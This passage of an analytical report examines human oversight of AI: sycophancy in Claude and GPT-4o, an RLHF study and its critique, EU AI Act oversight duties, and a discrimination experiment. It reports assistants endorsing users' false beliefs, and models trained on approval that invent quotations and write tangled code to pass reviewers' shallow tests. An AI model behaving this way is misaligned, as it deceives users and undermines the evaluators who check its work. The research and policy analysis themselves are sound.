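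Whether people would come back is less certain, because they only stated an intention after one conversation with an assistant they hadn't chosen and couldn't compare with another. The result is still stronger than those from experiments on designs that force people to think, where lower ratings for trust and future use were not statistically significant.

### How users rate conversations that mislead them

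Anthropic has studied ratings from ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could "disempower" users by giving them a false picture of reality, replacing their moral judgement with the AI's, or leading them to hand over personal decisions, such as what to write to a partner. An AI model classified the conversations, and its labels were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale more than 95% of the time.

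In 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, the most common severe risk was distorting the user's view of reality, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. This risk usually came from sycophantic agreement rather than invented facts. For example, Claude sometimes confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least one moderate or severe risk, compared with under 1% of those on software. So the risk is small for most people but concentrated in conversations where answers are hard to check.

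The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This held in every subject area, so the difference wasn't simply due to people giving more generous ratings when they talk about relationships.

Users also rated harmful conversations lower when they noticed the harm than when they didn't. The share of positive ratings was above average when there were signs that a user had come to believe something false, but well below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their own values. Users in the second group often expressed regret, for example after sending a message that Claude wrote and then feeling that "it wasn't me".

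These are correlations, so nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. Each rating also covered a whole conversation, so a user might have liked the sympathy and not the false claim. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

Another result in the same paper weakens the link between ratings and behaviour. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into disempowering answers, and had Claude answer each one 32 times. They then picked the answers that scored highest on a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. This barely changed the share of disempowering answers. Users' raw ratings favoured such answers, but the reward model was roughly neutral. A developer can therefore collect ratings from people who like flattery without training the assistant to flatter them, if other signals counteract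 it. But a neutral reward model does not remove a habit the assistant already has. The researchers also found that the AI they used to judge the answers was inconsistent.

### Evaluators who accepted more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how many errors people caught, which none of the work above did. They trained small models on approval using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which relies on people's ratings, and compared how well people could judge the answers before and after the training.

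In one task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a long story and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right, and could consult the story. In the other task, a model wrote a short program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to test it. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

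The researchers trained the story model separately with two reward models, one built from judgements of similar arguments and the other from people's general preferences between chatbots. They rewarded the programming model when a program passed its two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that evaluators mostly ran a few simple tests. The table shows catch rates, calculated from the published figures, for questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

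| Task | Catch rate before training | Catch rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, rewarded for convincing arguments | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Story questions, rewarded for general preferences | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs, rewarded for passing easy tests | 70.4% | 52.1% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the assistant's answers after its training, although the answers were hardly any more accurate. On the story questions, evaluators caught fewer errors than they would have by flipping a coin.

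The evaluators tried as hard after training as before. They still used the full three minutes on the stories, and spent slightly longer on the programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). But the errors had become harder to spot. The story model invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed the full set. This differs from complacency because it misleads even reviewers who are trying. When the researchers instead rewarded a model for being correct, its accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled evaluators much less often.

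### What a later test found

The story experiment had serious flaws. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the training software cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story, so it couldn't recognise the right answer, and the model being trained usually couldn't know it. That left sounding convincing as the main way to score well. When the critics reran the original training, the model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

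They then fixed one of the two story experiments, using a newer model that could read the full text and reason before answering. Training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy in the original experiment had stayed at about 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, it learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

Wen's team replied that many companies also have to shorten texts during training, and that people with little time can't check a long article either. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll include this reply alongside their criticism in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. The reply is somewhat persuasive, since many real ratings come from people who haven't checked the answer. But Wen's original paper presented its training as standard practice and didn't mention these limits.

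The programming result has held up better. The software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. However, the result comes from only ten evaluators, and the rise in their error rate was barely significant (p = 0.049).

The critics did not repeat the part with human evaluators. Their test therefore shows that training on approval can make a model more accurate if both models have the information they need, but not whether people would catch more or fewer of its remaining errors. Both could affect how many wrong answers people accept. If a model is wrong 51% of the time and people accept 46.7% of its errors, they accept wrong answers to 24% of all questions. If training cuts the error rate to 28% but people accept 70.2% of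 the errors, that share falls to 20%, so users would be slightly better off despite being much worse at catching errors.

Of all the evidence on user approval, the programming experiment comes closest to showing that pleasing the reviewer weakens the check. It shows that this can happen when the reward and the reviewer rely on equally shallow checks, but not how often it happens in commercial assistants, which are far larger and learn from many signals besides approval. The experiment also concerned evaluators' approval, not their comfort. Nobody asked whether the misleading programs were more pleasant to review, and they probably weren't, because their code was tangled.

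### Whether flattery pays

The critics also distinguish between feedback from paid evaluators and feedback from ordinary users. Evaluators have instructions and sometimes earn a bonus for being right. Users choose which responses to rate, often ones about their own lives, so their ratings are more likely to reward flattery. The critics consider it clear that training on user feedback has already led commercial systems to mislead people.

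The GPT-4o episode is also the best evidence that flattery can hurt a company. Users complained within days, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to The Decoder. OpenAI said that sycophantic conversations could be unsettling and cause distress, and it withdrew an update that had done well in its user tests. However, it didn't say whether anyone had cancelled a subscription or used ChatGPT less. Users may also have objected mainly because the flattery was so obvious. Participants in Cheng's experiments couldn't tell that one version was less objective than the other, so they had no reason to complain about it.

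There is some evidence that agreement keeps people talking. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with AI, cites work by Moore and colleagues in which conversations tended to continue when a chatbot endorsed a user's delusions. The agreement may not be the cause, since people with strong delusions may both talk for longer and draw more agreement from the chatbot. Longer conversations aren't always profitable, because a subscriber on a fixed fee costs more to serve the more they write.

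Making an assistant less sycophantic doesn't seem technically difficult. Cheng's team modified models to flatter less, and found that even telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical. Developers therefore have one less excuse for keeping the flattery, but a developer that reduced it might see its ratings fall.

One way to reduce that conflict is to collect ratings later, which fits OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Judging by the Claude ratings, this would probably help with some errors but not others. Someone who sends a message written by an AI and regrets it the next day might change a thumbs-up to a thumbs-down, but someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy may be just as satisfied a month later. To catch errors of the second kind, developers need people who can check the facts independently, or test questions with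 known answers where the agreeable answer is wrong.

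## The EU AI Act's duty of human oversight

The maker of a chat assistant can mostly decide how easy its answers should be to check. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, gives companies less choice over systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. The people who oversee these systems have to catch output that could harm someone's health, safety or fundamental rights, such as advice to refuse a loan because of the applicant's nationality.

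### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 mainly concerns the maker, which the Act calls the provider. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use. It can build safeguards into the product, specify measures for the customer to take, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to:

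- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- stop it safely.

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities if they consider the second check disproportionate.

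Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system, called the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. It must also monitor the system, suspend use if the system appears to present a risk, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. The deployer can still decide how to organise its own staff and resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures.

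Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe the division of responsibility between provider and deployer as asymmetric. The provider must enable awareness of automation bias, while the deployer decides how many cases a reviewer gets and whether a manager complains when the queue grows. Awareness is also a weak remedy, since the students in Skitka's study still followed much of the wrong advice after a lesson about automation bias.

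### When the duties apply

Neither article applies yet. Most high-risk systems would have had to comply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties a few days before that date. Its stated reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

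| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by then | The first significant change to their design |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The Omnibus also weakened a rule that already applies. Article 4 used to require companies to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. Companies now have to "support the development" of that knowledge, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

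Few of the products in the earlier cases will come directly under Article 14. Aircraft and cars have their own EU laws, and coding agents and chat assistants are not normally high-risk unless someone adapts them for a use listed in the Act. Article 14 most clearly covers software that marks polyps or tumours, but even for this software the Commission can limit the Act's requirements where existing product law gives equal protection.

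### Complying while catching almost nothing

The table compares safeguards from the earlier cases with the text of the two articles.

| Safeguard | Do Articles 14 and 26 require it? |
|---|---|
| Power to reject the output or stop the system | Yes |
| Training | Yes, with no set content or frequency |
| A second reviewer | Only for remote biometric identification |
| A limit on workload | No, only the "necessary support" |
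| Regular practice without the AI | No |
| Planted tests | No |
| A minimum catch rate | No |

Suppose a bank gives each loan officer 200 AI recommendations to review a day, which leaves about 2 minutes and 15 seconds per case. The officers have taken a course that covers automation bias, and their screen has a button for rejecting the AI's advice. The bank and its supplier would probably pass a checklist review even though the officers catch only one in 50 of the AI's errors.

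A regulator could still object that nobody is overseeing the system "effectively". The supplier might reply that Article 14 requires a system that people *can* oversee, and that the bank overloaded them. The bank might answer that it followed the supplier's instructions and was free to organise its own staff. The regulator could also cite Article 9, which requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance. Article 9 doesn't mention the reviewer's catch rate, but the regulator could argue that the metrics should include it. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such questions authoritatively, as the European Commission (2026) noted in draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

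Those guidelines leave the requirements themselves to later guidance, and the Omnibus requires the Commission to cover both articles in it. DIN, Germany's standards body, has also published the English draft of a European standard on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which was open for comment until 7 October. DIN says the standard is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so it may do little about workload, which the customer controls.

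*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says tests could range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. But an experiment needn't be very expensive. If ten loan officers each judged 300 cases, 30 of them with planted errors, the supplier could estimate the share of planted errors they caught overall to within about six percentage points. At 2 minutes and 15 seconds per case and $51 an hour, the officers' time would cost about $5,700. Preparing realistic errors would add to the cost, but the supplier could spread it over many banks.

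EU law already relies on measured performance in airport security, where a screener who catches too few planted weapons must take extra training. The AI Act has no equivalent rule for a loan officer overseeing an AI system. Such a rule would be harder to write, because people can agree more easily on what a gun looks like than on which loans a bank should have made.

### Professionals with a discriminatory adviser

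The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could return or keep money lent to them. These people became the job and loan applicants, and the researchers trained two kinds of AI on their results. The "generic" kind used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" kind ignored gender and nationality.

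Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with the generic AI, the fair AI or no AI. They earned more if an applicant they chose had done well at the sums or returned more money. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally often. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. The fair AI removed this bias, while the generic AI turned it into a bias against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

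Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Following every recommendation would have earned most of them significantly more. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias, a tendency to rely on it too much. The professionals probably reduced the effect of the generic AI's bias, since an AI deciding alone would have chosen the applicant it graded higher every time. But they rejected the fair AI's advice just as readily, partly in favour of applicants who matched their own preferences. A warning about automation bias would not have corrected this, and might have led them to override the fair AI even more.

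The experiment tests an assumption behind Article 14 rather than the article itself. None of the participants had a legal duty to prevent discrimination, and they earned more for picking high performers. The generic AI was also more accurate in the researchers' tests (about 92%, versus 85% for the fair one), so a professional who rejected its discriminatory advice might have earned less. The tasks were artificial, and participants never learned how their choices turned out.

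Discrimination is also hard to detect in a single case, because a reviewer who picks a man over a woman may have a good reason. The bias shows only across many decisions. If a reviewer chose the man in 55% of evenly matched pairs, an auditor would need about 780 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the bias. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the full report on the experiment, therefore recommends monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and giving reviewers data on their own performance and biases. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system, but doesn't explicitly require them to monitor the reviewers.

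### Green's critique

Ben Green of the University of Michigan made the best-known case against such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and argued that most people cannot do the oversight these policies require.

Green argues that an ineffective safeguard can also be worse than none. A government agency might hesitate to let a flawed algorithm decide who gets a benefit, but go ahead if an official has to sign each decision. The signature reassures the public without improving the algorithm. When the algorithm harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the official, who had little chance of catching the error and no say in buying the system. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would review that justification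 before the agency could adopt the system.

The second part of this argument applies less well to the AI Act than to some other laws. The EU's data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company can try to escape the restriction by adding a person. According to the World Economic Forum, regulators do not accept a token reviewer and expect someone with the authority and knowledge to overrule the machine. Under the AI Act, adding a reviewer doesn't remove any obligations. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines. The Act also has separate requirements for data quality and accuracy. Articles 14 and 26 put their duties on companies and public bodies rather than on the individual reviewer.

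Supporters of a legal duty can also reply that reviewers would be worse off without one. Without the duty, a loan officer who asks for more time just looks slow. Once Article 26 applies, the officer can argue that the law requires the bank to provide the necessary support, which gives the compliance department a reason to listen. The duty could also protect reviewers whose managers think they reject the AI's advice too often.

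I find this reply convincing about formal authority, but less convincing about whether people will use it. The Joint Research Centre also interviewed 13 of the professionals. They generally put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. An employer that wants quick approvals will probably still get them from such professionals. Green's demand for evidence would help more, because an employer that had to report the share of errors its overseers caught would have a reason to want them caught.

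### What the law does to the maker's incentive

A legal duty can weaken the incentive to remove an unpopular check because the duty also binds competitors. If every supplier of hiring software must explain how to interpret its recommendations and let users override them, none can win customers by omitting either. Airlines keep paying for simulator training for much the same reason.

The Act also allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for most breaches by providers or deployers, including breaches of these two articles. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. If a bank saves €500,000 a year by giving its reviewers too little time, a €15 million fine would deter it if the chance of a fine each year were more than one in 30. For a bank with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million, so a chance of more than one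 in 600 would be enough. But regulators rarely impose the maximum, and they would first have to prove that the oversight was inadequate, which is difficult if nobody has measured it.

Liability depends on the harm rather than on the paperwork. The EU's revised product liability rules cover software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient injured by a defective system can claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. The maker can't reduce what it owes by arguing that a doctor should have caught the error, which addresses part of Green's worry about blame. As with the Florida verdict against Tesla, the maker bears some of a stranger's loss. But the rules don't cover discrimination or purely financial losses, so they would not help a rejected loan applicant.

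The Act leaves the incentive much the same where users are most free to choose comfort. Anthropic didn't need a regulator's approval to replace permission prompts that users nearly always approved, and no provision on human oversight would stop a chat company from making its assistant more flattering. Even for high-risk systems, a provider that has met the minimum gains nothing under Article 14 by helping overseers catch more errors, unless customers ask for evidence that they do.

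The exemption for older systems could discourage improvements. If a company sells one unit of a hiring system before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model to private employers without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Redesigning a weak review screen to help reviewers catch more errors might count as a significant change and bring the whole system under the Act. Few companies will leave their software unchanged for long, so the exemption may matter less each year.
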